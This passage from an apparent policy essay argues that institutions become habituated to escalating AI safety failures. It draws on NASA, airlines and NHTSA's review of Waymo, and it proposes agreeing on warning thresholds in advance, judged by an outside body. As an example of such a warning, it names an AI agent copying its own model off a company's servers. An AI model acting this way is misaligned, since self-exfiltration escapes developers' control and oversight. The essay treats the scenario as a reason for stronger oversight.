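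Habituation is most likely when people judge each failure against the previous one. If every incident is 20 percent worse than the one before, none looks like much of a change, but after ten increases the incidents are more than six times as bad. NASA's managers judged O-ring damage in much the same way. Familiar surroundings can also cause habituation, as may have happened when OpenAI's staff let the hacking test continue in June.

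Institutions are more likely to learn from failures when someone has to respond to each one by a fixed standard, as OpenAI's August rule on alarms requires. If AI developers are like the airlines that improved more after failures with different causes, they will also learn more from varied failures. Having an outsider check the repair, as NHTSA did with Waymo, makes it harder for a company to treat a quick fix as evidence that it has learned.

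People who want stronger rules can also cause habituation. If they present every odd laboratory result as a near-catastrophe, officials will have good reason to discount the next claim. A better approach is to agree before an incident on what would count as a warning and what should follow. For example, a government could ask developers now whether they would stop training if an agent copied its own model off the company's servers, and publish their answers. The agreement should also name an outside body to decide whether the event has happened, because a developer that had promised to stop would have a strong incentive to classify it as something else.
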